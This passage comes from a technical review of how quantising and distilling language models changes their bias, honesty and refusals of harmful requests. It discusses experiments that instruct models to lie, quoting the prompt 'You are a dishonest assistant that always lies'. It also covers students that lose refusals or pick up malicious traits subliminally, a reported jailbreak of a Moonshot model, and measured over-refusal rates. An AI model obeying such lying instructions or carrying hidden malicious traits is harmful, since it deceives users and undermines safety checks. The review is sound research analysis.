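From the averages above, the score is 17.5 − 6.1 = 11.4 points at 16 bits and 24.2 − 12.7 = 11.5 points at 3 bits. A model can therefore guess much more often without any change in its score. This may partly explain why Hua and colleagues found almost no significant changes in BBQ scores, though they also stopped at 4 bits, and Rath and Maliakkal found much less damage at 4 bits than at 3.

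Rising perplexity gave some warning of new stereotyped answers, but it was a poor guide to how many to expect. Rath and Maliakkal report in their abstract that it rose by under 3% for every model at 4 bits, but their table lists 4.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.5% for Phi-3.5-mini. At 3 bits it rose by 10 to 83%, which a careful developer would notice. Mistral's perplexity rose less than Qwen's at 3 bits (10.2% against 27.5%), yet Mistral gave new stereotyped answers on nearly three times the share of questions.

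### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

In QuantiBias, Ferrara found no such drop on BBQ. Qwen3.6-27B answered about 97% of the questions correctly at every precision, even at 1.13 bits per weight. The number of bits alone cannot explain the difference, because Ferrara's 2.79-bit copy also had a smaller drop than Rath and Maliakkal's 3-bit ones. Model size may explain it, since Qwen3.6-27B has about four times as many weights as their largest model, but the quantisation methods also differed.

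The main test in QuantiBias has 320 open-ended requests in eight languages, covering 13 social categories such as religion and disability. Each request lets the model introduce a stereotype or leave it out. Two models judged the answers: Claude Sonnet-5, which comes from a different developer than the tested model, and Qwen3-8B, which belongs to the same family as the tested model.

| Result | 16 bits | 5.24 bits | 2.79 bits | 1.13 bits |
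| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Alarming but harmless requests refused | 33.2% | 33.0% | 33.4% | 34.0% |
| BBQ questions right | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| General knowledge questions right | 94.7% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 87.7% |
| Open-ended stereotypes, independent judge | – | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Open-ended stereotypes, same-family judge | – | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

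According to the independent judge, about one in four open-ended answers contained a stereotype, although the same copies scored almost perfectly on BBQ. This is good evidence that a developer who relies on refusals and multiple-choice questions will not learn how often a model produces stereotypes in open-ended answers.

The evidence that quantisation causes the stereotypes is weak, because the 16-bit model has no score and the independent judge found a roughly flat rate. The same-family judge found a steady rise, but it is the less reliable of the two. On a sample of 160 answers, its scores were uncorrelated with those of two independent judges, who agreed with each other on 85% of the answers.

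The same-family judge counted some answers as stereotypes when they were not. Ferrara had an independent judge rate 48 of the 1-bit version's flagged answers from 0 (no biased content) to 4. Ten scored 0, 33 scored 2 or more, meaning they stated a generalisation about a group, and none scored 4. In one of the more serious cases, the 1-bit version wrote that single parents may lack the time and energy to guide a child properly, a generalisation the 4-bit copy had not made.

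A second open-ended test gives better evidence of damage. It used prompts from CEB, one of Hua and colleagues' sources, and had about 960 answers for each version. The independent judge rated 13.5% of continuations as biased at 5.24 bits and 23.0% at 2.79 bits, an increase too large to be chance. The same-family judge also found an increase. The rate was higher still at about 1 bit, but Ferrara describes that version as a separate model, so it may differ in more than precision.

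The results for other models are less clear. On the main test, the independent judge's rate for Gemma-4-31B rose from 27.6% at 4.9 bits to 31.7% at 2.2 bits. Ferrara also compared 8-bit and 2-bit copies from five other model families and found no change larger than the margin of error. Going well below 4 bits probably increases stereotyping in some models. Hua and colleagues compared 4-bit copies with their 16-bit originals and found both increases and decreases in stereotyping.

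### Wrong answers and dishonest answers

Someone who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia is lying only if they know that it is Canberra; if they believe what they say, they are mistaken. A test that only counts right answers cannot distinguish lies from mistakes. Evidence that a language model is dishonest would have to include some sign that the right answer was available to it, such as the model giving that answer when asked plainly.

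Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, tested how accurate models were and how they responded when told to lie. For accuracy, they asked models to judge whether simple statements were true, such as a claim that a certain city is in India, and then used harder versions with "not", "and" or "or". They also used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which they tested in two 2-bit versions.

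| Version | Simple statements | Statements with "not" | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, truthful written answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 97.2% | 93.2% | 38.6% | 60.1% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 95.1% | 91.8% | 36.5% | 59.6% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 96.8% | 93.4% | 36.3% | 59.2% |
| 2-bit, AQLM-PV 1x16 | 85.1% | 92.0% | 31.9% | 59.7% |
| 2-bit, AQLM-PV 2x8 | 68.5% | 49.4% | 30.6% | 56.2% |

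At 4 bits the losses were small. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by about two points, or some 18 questions. At 2 bits the damage depended heavily on the version, and the 2x8 version did no better than guessing on statements with "not". (Fu and colleagues write that the 1x16 version got much worse, but their table shows the reverse.) Size helped, and a Llama model with 70 billion weights still judged 97.2% of the simple statements correctly at 2 bits.

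One 4-bit copy, the AWQ version of Qwen2.5-14B, lost much more. Its score on pairs of statements joined by "and" fell from 91.8% to 73.7%, while the GPTQ copy of the same model scored 93.4%.

For TruthfulQA's written answers, the instructions told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, and a judge scored each answer as truthful or not and informative or not. Informative answers rose from 27.5% at 16 bits to 44.2% in the 2-bit copy (1x16), while truthful answers stayed at about 60%. The 2-bit copy may therefore have admitted ignorance less often, much as Rath and Maliakkal's 3-bit copies chose "unknown" less often.

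The scores are not enough to confirm this. "I have no comment" should always count as truthful, but 72.5% of the original model's answers were uninformative and only 60.1% were truthful. At least 12.4% of its answers were therefore both uninformative and untruthful, so a low informativeness score does not always mean the model declined to answer.

### Instructions to lie

Fu and colleagues also put an instruction before each true-or-false statement. One was "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies", and others told the model to be honest or simply to judge the statement. They tried six wordings of each kind of instruction.

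The instructions to lie often made models give false answers, at full precision (16 bits) as well as at 4 and 2 bits. Fu and colleagues present this as a weakness of quantised models, but they leave it to future work to test whether quantisation makes a model more susceptible. Their experiment therefore gives no reason to think that quantised models are more likely to lie when told to.

Obeying a user's instruction to lie is also not clearly dishonest, because the user knows that the answer will be false and nobody is deceived. In a better test of honesty, a company would instruct the model to conceal a product's fault from customers, and researchers would compare how often the original and the quantised copy tell a customer the truth.

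Fu and colleagues also checked whether a model's activations still separate true statements from false ones. They trained a simple classifier on the activations just before the model's answer, using statements on five topics, and tested it on a sixth. In the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier was right nearly every time for both the 16-bit model and its 4-bit AWQ copy, whether the model was told to answer honestly or deceptively.

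Quantisation to 4 bits had evidently not erased this information. Fu and colleagues describe the model as still "knowing" the truth internally, but this slightly overstates the evidence, because a classifier can find information in activations that the model does not use when choosing its answer. The statements were about simple facts, such as the symbols of chemical elements, so the result may not hold for obscure ones.

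### Rare words

Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested the effect of rarity more directly. They chose 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous" and "dirge", which typically appear about once in five million words of text. They tested 27 models, with 0.35 to 14 billion weights, in llama.cpp's k-quant formats. They asked each model to write three sentences containing a given word and, separately, to define it in one sentence.

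Singh and colleagues used a language model as their main judge of the definitions. A program that compared the definitions with a list of synonyms was stricter but measured similar losses. A person who checked 65 definitions against dictionaries agreed with the language model on 62.

The table shows the relative change in five models' scores from 16 bits to Q2_K, a format with roughly 2.6 bits per weight. A model that defined 80% of the words at 16 bits and 40% in Q2_K would have a change of −50%.

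| Model | Sentences containing the rare word | Right definitions, rare words | Right definitions, common words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFM2-700M | −8.9% | −41.8% | +3.9% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | −2.1% | −43.6% | −12.0% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −4.1% | −49.0% | −7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −32.5% | −66.6% | −36.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −4.5% | −14.1% | +3.7% |

At 16 bits, Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Its Q2_K copy output that the term was not a recognised English word and was perhaps a misspelling of "dire". When asked to use the word in sentences, it wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe".

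Writing the word is the easier task, because the prompt already contains it and the program did not check whether the sentence made sense. The difference between the two tasks is therefore no evidence about rarity. A better comparison is between rare and common words in the definition task alone. In all eight models with under 2 billion weights, rare words lost more than common ones, and the difference was significant in six. (One of the eight had no Q2_K file, so its result comes from a 3-bit format.)

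The pattern also held within the rare words. Of the words that Granite-4.0-H-1B could define at 16 bits, its Q2_K copy could no longer define 57% of the rarest third and 37% of the least rare third. Five of the six other small models with a Q2_K file showed a similar trend.

This is the most direct evidence so far that quantisation can damage rare things more than common ones, but it applies mainly to small models at very low precision. In the Q4_K_M format, none of the 27 models with at least a billion weights lost a significant number of definitions. Most models with around 3 billion weights or more lost no more than 14% even in Q2_K, although one with 3.8 billion lost 43% and three files were too badly damaged to use.

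Rarity may also matter because it leaves small margins. A model that saw a word only a few times in training may only slightly prefer the right definition. Singh and colleagues did not measure margins, so they cannot separate these explanations. Definitions also differ from safety behaviours, since a model might rarely see a particular jailbreak in training and still refuse it by a wide margin. It can generalise from other refusals in a way it cannot from other words.

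Across nine sets of files, those with larger increases in perplexity generally lost more definitions, but the relationship was loose. Q2_K raised perplexity by 44.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 47.6% in Granite-4.0-H-1B, yet Qwen lost 3.6% of its definitions and Granite lost 43.6%. The losses also varied with the source of the file. Ollama's Q2_K copy of Llama-3.2-1B lost 61.1% of its definitions, while Unsloth's copy lost 43.6%.

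Other standard scores can understate a loss in the same way. Singh and colleagues cite work on quantised models by Marchisio and colleagues (2024), in which performance in Japanese dropped by 1.7% on automatic tests but by 16.0% when people rated the models' answers to realistic prompts.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) reports results on PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects. The original models knew much more about the famous subjects, and this remained true after mild compression, including 4-bit quantisation. But the compressed models kept a larger share of their correct answers about obscure subjects than about famous ones, so rare facts do not follow the same rule as rare words. At 2 bits, accuracy was close to zero for every group, so the groups could not be compared.

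Measuring the share of correct answers retained accounts for the original models' lower accuracy on obscure subjects, but not for whether they knew those answers or guessed them. Some may have been easy to guess, such as the occupation of a person whose name appears in a question about sport, and a quantised model could still guess them after losing the knowledge. Still, the result makes it unlikely that quantisation always removes the rarest knowledge first.

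## What distillation leaves out

A quantised model starts with everything the original could do, but a distilled student may get no training on a behaviour that its transfer set doesn't elicit. Many students can already refuse harmful requests before distillation, and the training can weaken those refusals too.

### Three forms of distillation

In the first form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every token. The usual loss is the one given earlier, Σ *p* · log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's. Computing it requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model often withhold.

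In the second form, the student trains on the teacher's written answers. The loss for each token the teacher wrote is −log *q*, which falls as the student gives that token a higher probability.

In the third form, on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answer and the teacher scores each token by the probability the teacher assigns to it. A common loss swaps the two models in the first formula, giving Σ *q* · log(*q*/*p*).

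Suppose that after a harmful request, the teacher assigns a probability of 0.9 to starting its reply with "I", as in "I can't help", and 0.1 to starting with "Sure", while the student assigns 0.5 to each. The loss is 0.37 in the first form, 0.69 in the second if the teacher wrote "I", and 0.51 in the third. All three push the student towards refusing.

The forms differ in which rare responses they can pass on. If the teacher responds to a prompt in a certain way one time in 50, a single written answer will probably not show it, but the teacher's probabilities include it. The first two forms also usually train the student on text it did not write, so the student gets little training in stopping after it has wrongly started with "Sure, here is". On-policy distillation can provide that training, because the teacher scores the student's own mistakes. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes an on-policy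 method in which students learned a teacher's safety behaviour without its tendency to refuse harmless requests.

### Five prompts in 100,000

Suppose a transfer set has 100,000 prompts and users call for some behaviour once in 20,000 prompts. It appears about five times. Suppose also that the student's loss on each of those five is 2 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. If the teacher always refuses these requests, a loss of 2 nats means that the student refuses with a probability of e⁻², or about 14%. The effect on the average loss is

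5 · 2 / 100,000 = 0.0001 nats

A developer who watches the average loss will not notice this. Even in a set of 15,000 prompts that call for the behaviour at the same rate, there is a 47% chance that it never comes up. A small student also has limited capacity, and improving by 0.001 nats on every ordinary prompt would lower the average loss ten times as much as learning the rare behaviour perfectly.

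The developer can change this by choosing different prompts. If 1,000 of the 100,000 called for the behaviour, the same error would add 0.02 nats, 200 times as much. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) shows how strongly a student can copy behaviour that the transfer set covers. Its training sets differed only in the teacher's actions. Students of one teacher never broke the policy, while students of a teacher prone to violations often did.

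Counting exact matches understates what a student can learn, because the student may generalise from refusing to help with explosives to refusing to help with nerve agents. Some traits pass to students even when developers have filtered the data to remove them, according to *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026).

The mix of prompts in the transfer set determines how much each behaviour counts in the loss, so the set stands in for the eventual users, as the typical listener in a codec's model of hearing stands in for the actual audience. An encoder has the complete recording, so at a higher bit rate it can keep a sound that it would otherwise discard. Similarly, using more bits in a quantised model usually restores what rounding damaged. But if the transfer set contains no example of a behaviour, training a bigger student on the same set for longer does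 not add one.

### Which baselines are needed

A distilled model that answers harmful requests may have failed to copy its teacher's refusals, or it may have lost refusals it had before distillation. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) could also have caused that loss, even without a teacher. These made-up results show how to tell the three explanations apart.

| Model | Harmful requests answered |
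| --- | --- |
| Teacher | 2% |
| Student before distillation | 10% |
| Student after distillation | 25% |
| Same student, fine-tuned on the same prompts with other answers | 21% |

The distilled student is 23 points worse than its teacher, so it did not copy the teacher's refusals. It is 15 points worse than it was before distillation, so it has lost some of its own refusals. But 11 of those 15 points also appear without the teacher, which leaves 4 that distillation might have added.

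Few distillation studies include a random control, although it can change the conclusion. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that random controls often matched or exceeded the accuracy gains credited to distillation. Random controls could also match or exceed the harm attributed to it.

### Harmless tasks that weaken refusals

The most informative experiment has that control. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three chat models into smaller ones from the same families. They trained the smaller models on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers. Half of the loss came from matching the teacher's probabilities and half from the reference answers. The control used only the reference answers.

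The table shows how often each student gave harmful answers on SORRY-Bench and on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests.

| Student and test | Before | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
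| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Every student became less safe, although the training data contained nothing harmful. Fine-tuning without a teacher did slightly more damage than distillation to Qwen, and to Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Distillation seems to have done more damage to Llama, especially on HarmBench, and to Gemma on HarmBench. The results are therefore good evidence that training on harmless tasks makes models refuse fewer harmful requests, but weaker evidence that distillation is worse than other fine-tuning. The main results do not include the teachers' scores, so they do not show how far each student fell short of its teacher.

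These students trained on prompts in the chat format, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that training on many harmless examples in this format weakens the link between those markers and refusing. Training on the same text without the markers did much less damage, so they propose training on plain text and then using the model in the chat format. Their own tests give a reason for caution about this proposal. The next table shows the change in harmful answers on SORRY-Bench, in percentage points, for students distilled on plain text.

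| Student | Tested in the chat format | Tested on plain text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.6 | +15.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.1 | +21.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.4 | +12.7 |

The students lost refusals mainly in the format they had trained on, so a test in the chat format would have missed most of the loss. The pattern is less consistent on HarmBench, where the Llama student gave 17.6 points more harmful answers in the chat format and 2.1 points fewer on plain text.

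Distillation also changed the refusal direction far more than quantisation did in Kadadekar's copies. The cosine similarity between the refusal directions of the quantised copies and the original models stayed above 0.97. After distillation in the chat format, the similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. The change in direction again predicted behaviour poorly, since Llama had the smallest change and the largest rise on HarmBench.

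### When the transfer set is full of refusals

If missing refusals were the only problem, a transfer set of harmful requests should solve it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, using about 28,000 prompts in ten languages. They trained three chat models on written answers from a teacher model, OpenAI's o1-mini. They then tested the models on 3,150 other harmful prompts, some in languages missing from the transfer set. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these prompts.

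| Student | Before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The rise for Llama could be chance, but Gemma and Qwen became less safe in repeated runs. Every student stayed above the teacher's 3.1%, so none fully copied its safety.

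Zhang and colleagues blame the kind of answers the teacher gave. Another model classified 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which stay safe while discussing a nearly harmful topic, such as a controversial part of history. A student may learn from boundary answers to engage with a dangerous request without learning where the teacher would stop. The last column supports this explanation, because removing the answers that weren't simple refusals made two of the three students safer than they originally were.

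It is not the whole explanation, since Gemma still got worse. Scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, also fell by 4 to 9 points whichever answers the student models were trained on, which looks like a general effect of this fine-tuning. No run used the same prompts with answers from another source, so we can't tell whether o1-mini was an unusually bad teacher. The test also had no harmless prompts to check for over-refusal.

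Some of the unsafe answers appeared because Qwen had become better at replying in Swahili, which was not in the transfer set. Before training, 87% of its Swahili replies were incoherent or irrelevant. After training, that share was about 10 percentage points lower, and the share of unsafe replies had risen by a similar amount. Qwen had probably never learned to refuse those requests in Swahili, and its poor Swahili had kept it from answering them.

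### DeepSeek's distilled models

In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released six models distilled from R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These students trained on 800,000 written samples. Researchers at the telecoms company China Unicom tested them in Chinese and compared each with a chat model that they treated as its pre-distillation version (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*). The R1 column is calculated from their averages with and without R1.

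| Average | "Before" | Distilled | R1, the teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky questions refused | 60.7% | 59.4% | 67.6% |
| Harmful replies | 5.6% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Risky content recognised, multiple choice | 76.2% | 74.0% | 71.4% |

The students' refusal rate was about 8 points lower than R1's, and they gave more harmful replies, so they copied its refusals incompletely. Zhang, Lei and colleagues also conclude that distillation damaged the students' existing safety. Most of their comparisons cannot show this, because they compare a student with another model trained from the same base, rather than with the base model DeepSeek started from. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), five of the six students began as base models, which have not had the chat training that normally teaches refusals.

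The results for those five could even be evidence that distillation can pass on refusals. The students refused 60.2% of the risky questions on average, and their chat-trained counterparts refused 62.3%. Some of the students' refusals probably came from DeepSeek's samples, but showing this would require testing the base models too.

Only the largest student, with 70 billion weights, started from the chat model in the comparison. The percentages imply 463 questions in two groups.

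| Refusals by the 70-billion-weight model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about discrimination (197) | 51 | 39 |
| Questions about other violations of values (266) | 192 | 216 |
| All questions (463) | 243 | 255 |

Harmful replies fell from 32 to 16. Overall, distillation seems to have made this model slightly safer, but the model refused a quarter fewer questions about discrimination. The changes are small enough that chance could explain part of them, and there was no control model trained without a teacher.

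### Trustworthiness by training route

The same problem affects *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison of chat models with reasoning models made in three ways: fine-tuning on written reasoning, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and distillation. Its results are averages for each group.

| Measure | Chat models | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
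| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Refusals to judge everyday moral questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Refusals to answer questions about events after training | 24.5% | 77.4% | 16.7% | 8.2% |

The distilled models stayed closest to the chat models on toxicity, but they stereotyped twice as often and were much less likely to decline questions they lacked the information to answer. They were better at protecting personal data, leaking it 5.1% of the time when the prompt included examples of refusing to reveal it, compared with 22.4% for the chat models. On a separate set of harmful requests, the chat models scored 80% for safety and the distilled models scored 20%.

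That last difference is large, but it doesn't measure erosion. All four distilled models came from DeepSeek's series and started as base models, so they may never have had the refusal training that related models received.

The training routes also overlap. The fine-tuned models, called s1.1, were trained on reasoning that R1 generated, so they are distilled models too. DeepScaleR, one of the three reinforcement-learning models, started from one of DeepSeek's distilled models. The table is therefore useful for describing these models but a poor guide to whether distillation is safer than the alternatives.

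Kini and colleagues suggest that models become less trustworthy as their probabilities move further from the chat model's. They measure this distance with the same kind of formula as the distillation loss. On the neutral toxicity prompts, a distilled model was slightly further from the chat model than a reinforcement-learning model was (357 against 346). But the distilled group was less toxic than the reinforcement-learning group, so distance alone does not predict the damage.

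### Distillation, quantisation and pruning

*UniComp* compares the three kinds of compression directly. Its safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and avoidance of over-refusal. For both the safety and knowledge scores, 100 means that the compressed model did as well as the original.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | Llama-3.1-8B, safety | Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | Qwen2.5-7B, safety |
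| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 93.1 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9 | 84.4 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97.2 | 101.9 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| Wanda, half the weights deleted | 83.7 | 100.7 | 90.4 | 76.7 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights deleted | 85.5 | 100.9 | 93.4 | 78.3 |
| Distillation | 95.1 | 84.2 | 91.9 | 71.9 |

Distillation had the lowest safety score for both models, but by a small margin. On Llama, GPTQ scored almost the same as distillation, while pruning greatly reduced knowledge but not safety. On Qwen, pruning reduced safety nearly as much as distillation did. A second distilled version of Llama scored 86.4 for safety.

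Across 17 combinations of method and model, retained performance had a rank correlation of −0.04 with retained safety and 0.73 with retained truthfulness. Performance scores therefore helped predict lost truthfulness but not lost safety. With only 17 combinations, a moderate correlation with safety could have gone undetected.

These students also differ from most others because UniComp included only methods that cut down the teacher and then train what remains to imitate the original. Such a student starts with part of the teacher's weights, so it may inherit a behaviour that the transfer set lacks. The losses could come from the cutting, the training or both. As with DeepSeek's models, a student that had missed the original's chat training would score low on safety for that reason alone.

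### Models distilled without permission

Some developers distil their competitors' models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic considers models made this way "unlikely to retain" safeguards against uses such as developing bioweapons. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published the same day by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that distilled models can keep strong coding abilities while learning "little, if any" of the original's safety training. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) repeated that the practice copies abilities without "proportionally robust safeguards".

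Neither February statement reports a test, but the transfer-set argument supports both. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and tool use. Claude would rarely refuse prompts for these tasks. Companies may also screen requests with separate filters, which a student model cannot copy by imitating the teacher's answers.

One experiment with a narrow transfer set fits this argument. According to the security company Penligent, the firm CTGT used a DeepSeek model in July 2026 to improve the financial reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The student improved at finance but did not significantly acquire the teacher's selective responses to sensitive prompts. The experiment covered only one pair of models, and many users would be glad to avoid the behaviour that was lost.

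Failing to copy a teacher's refusals does not leave a model without any, because its developer can train it to refuse separately. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a recent Moonshot model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, though its refusals did not hold up under attack. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, reportedly refused fewer requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons than leading American models did. That result comes from a paper by Yong and colleagues, as summarised in Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*

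Neither result shows what distillation did to these models, since Moonshot may have given them more or less safety training of its own. To find out, a tester would need copies of a model from before and after it trained on Claude's answers, and probably only its developer has those.

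## Traits that distillation passes on unasked

Several experiments since 2025 show that a student can learn traits its transfer set does not display, so a developer who reads through the teacher's answers may not know everything the student will learn from them. After training on answers about other subjects, students have acquired preferences, weaker refusals and a greater readiness to accept harm.

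### Learning to like cats from numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that language models can pass on traits through unrelated data, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original procedure:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, telling it that it loves cats.
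2. Ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Train the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

When the animal was a wolf, a Qwen student named it in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training.

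Harmful traits can be passed on as well as harmless ones like a favourite animal. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, told a teacher to be malicious and had it write number sequences. A student trained on them, again a copy of the same Qwen model, gave malicious replies 45.2% of the time, while the original model gave none.

### Why shared starting weights matter

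The usual explanation assumes that the teacher and the student start from the same weights.

1. Training the teacher to have the trait changes its weights by a small amount Δ.
2. The same weights also produce its answers to unrelated prompts, so those outputs change too, by about *J*Δ. The matrix *J* records how much each output changes per unit change in each weight.
3. The student trains to match the new outputs. If it minimises ½||*J*δ − *J*Δ||², where δ is the change in its own weights, its first step is δ = η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size.
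4. The overlap between the two changes is Δ · δ = η||*J*Δ||², which cannot be negative.

The student's first step therefore points partly in the same direction as the teacher's change if that change affected the outputs at all, and it never points away from it. If the teacher acquired the trait in one small training step, the student's first step also moves the student closer to the trait.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and its tendency to name cats equals the first, *w*₁. Training raises the teacher's *w*₁ by 0.2. The student then adjusts both its weights until its number output has changed as much as the teacher's.

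| What the number output equals | Change in the teacher's number output | Changes in the student's *w*₁ and *w*₂ | Change in the student's tendency to name cats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *w*₁ + *w*₂ in both models | +0.2 | +0.1, +0.1 | +0.1 |
| *w*₁ + *w*₂ in the teacher, *w*₂ − *w*₁ in the student | +0.2 | −0.1, +0.1 | −0.1 |
| *w*₂ in both models | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the student acquires half the trait. In the second row, the student's weights affect the numbers differently, so training on the same data reduces its preference for cats. In the last row, the trait does not affect the numbers, so the student does not acquire it.

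The argument holds only for one small training step, and real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested many steps on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher trained only on the digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights and learned to match only the teacher's three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise. It then identified 55.3% of real digits correctly, averaged over 100 runs, where guessing would give about 10%.

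The student's training steps pointed slightly towards better digit reading 78% of the time, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student still matched the three outputs as well as before. Small but consistent improvements had evidently added up over many steps.

### Transfer between different models

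Transfer is usually much weaker when the teacher and student start from different weights. Liu and colleagues tried every pairing of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model, and trained each student on the quarter of the number sequences that looked most likely to produce transfer. In all six pairings of different models, fewer than 1% of the student's replies were malicious. Sharing a model did not guarantee transfer, since the rate was 8.2% when Gemma was both teacher and student but only 0.8% when Llama was both.

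A student may pick up a teacher's traits even when the two are different models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, whose starting weights and training text they could vary separately. Their control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than any control to name the teacher's animal, and the typical rise in probability among those students.

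| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared starting weights therefore help a great deal, but transfer can happen without them. A few students with different starting weights gained much more than the median, including one Pythia student that gained 61.1 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often took so much training that the student became worse at ordinary text.

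Part of the signal may simply be how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, and these retained 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia but 5 to 36% in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that in earlier work on other models, shuffling or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal. What carries the signal therefore seems to vary between models.

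Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of low-rank updates, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same result for three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, but that model had only 160 million weights. The effect can therefore occur without low-rank updates, but these studies provide little evidence that it does so in larger chat models.

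Whether the trait appears can also depend on the wording around the question. The Qwen student that named wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when Nief and colleagues left out the system prompt it had trained with. A tester who used a different system prompt could easily miss the trait.

### When token probabilities reveal the trait

Students can also pick up a trait from the teacher's token probabilities. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues had students write their own continuations of ordinary documents, then removed any that mentioned the teacher's favourite animal, a bear. The students then learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In a separate comparison, using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage.

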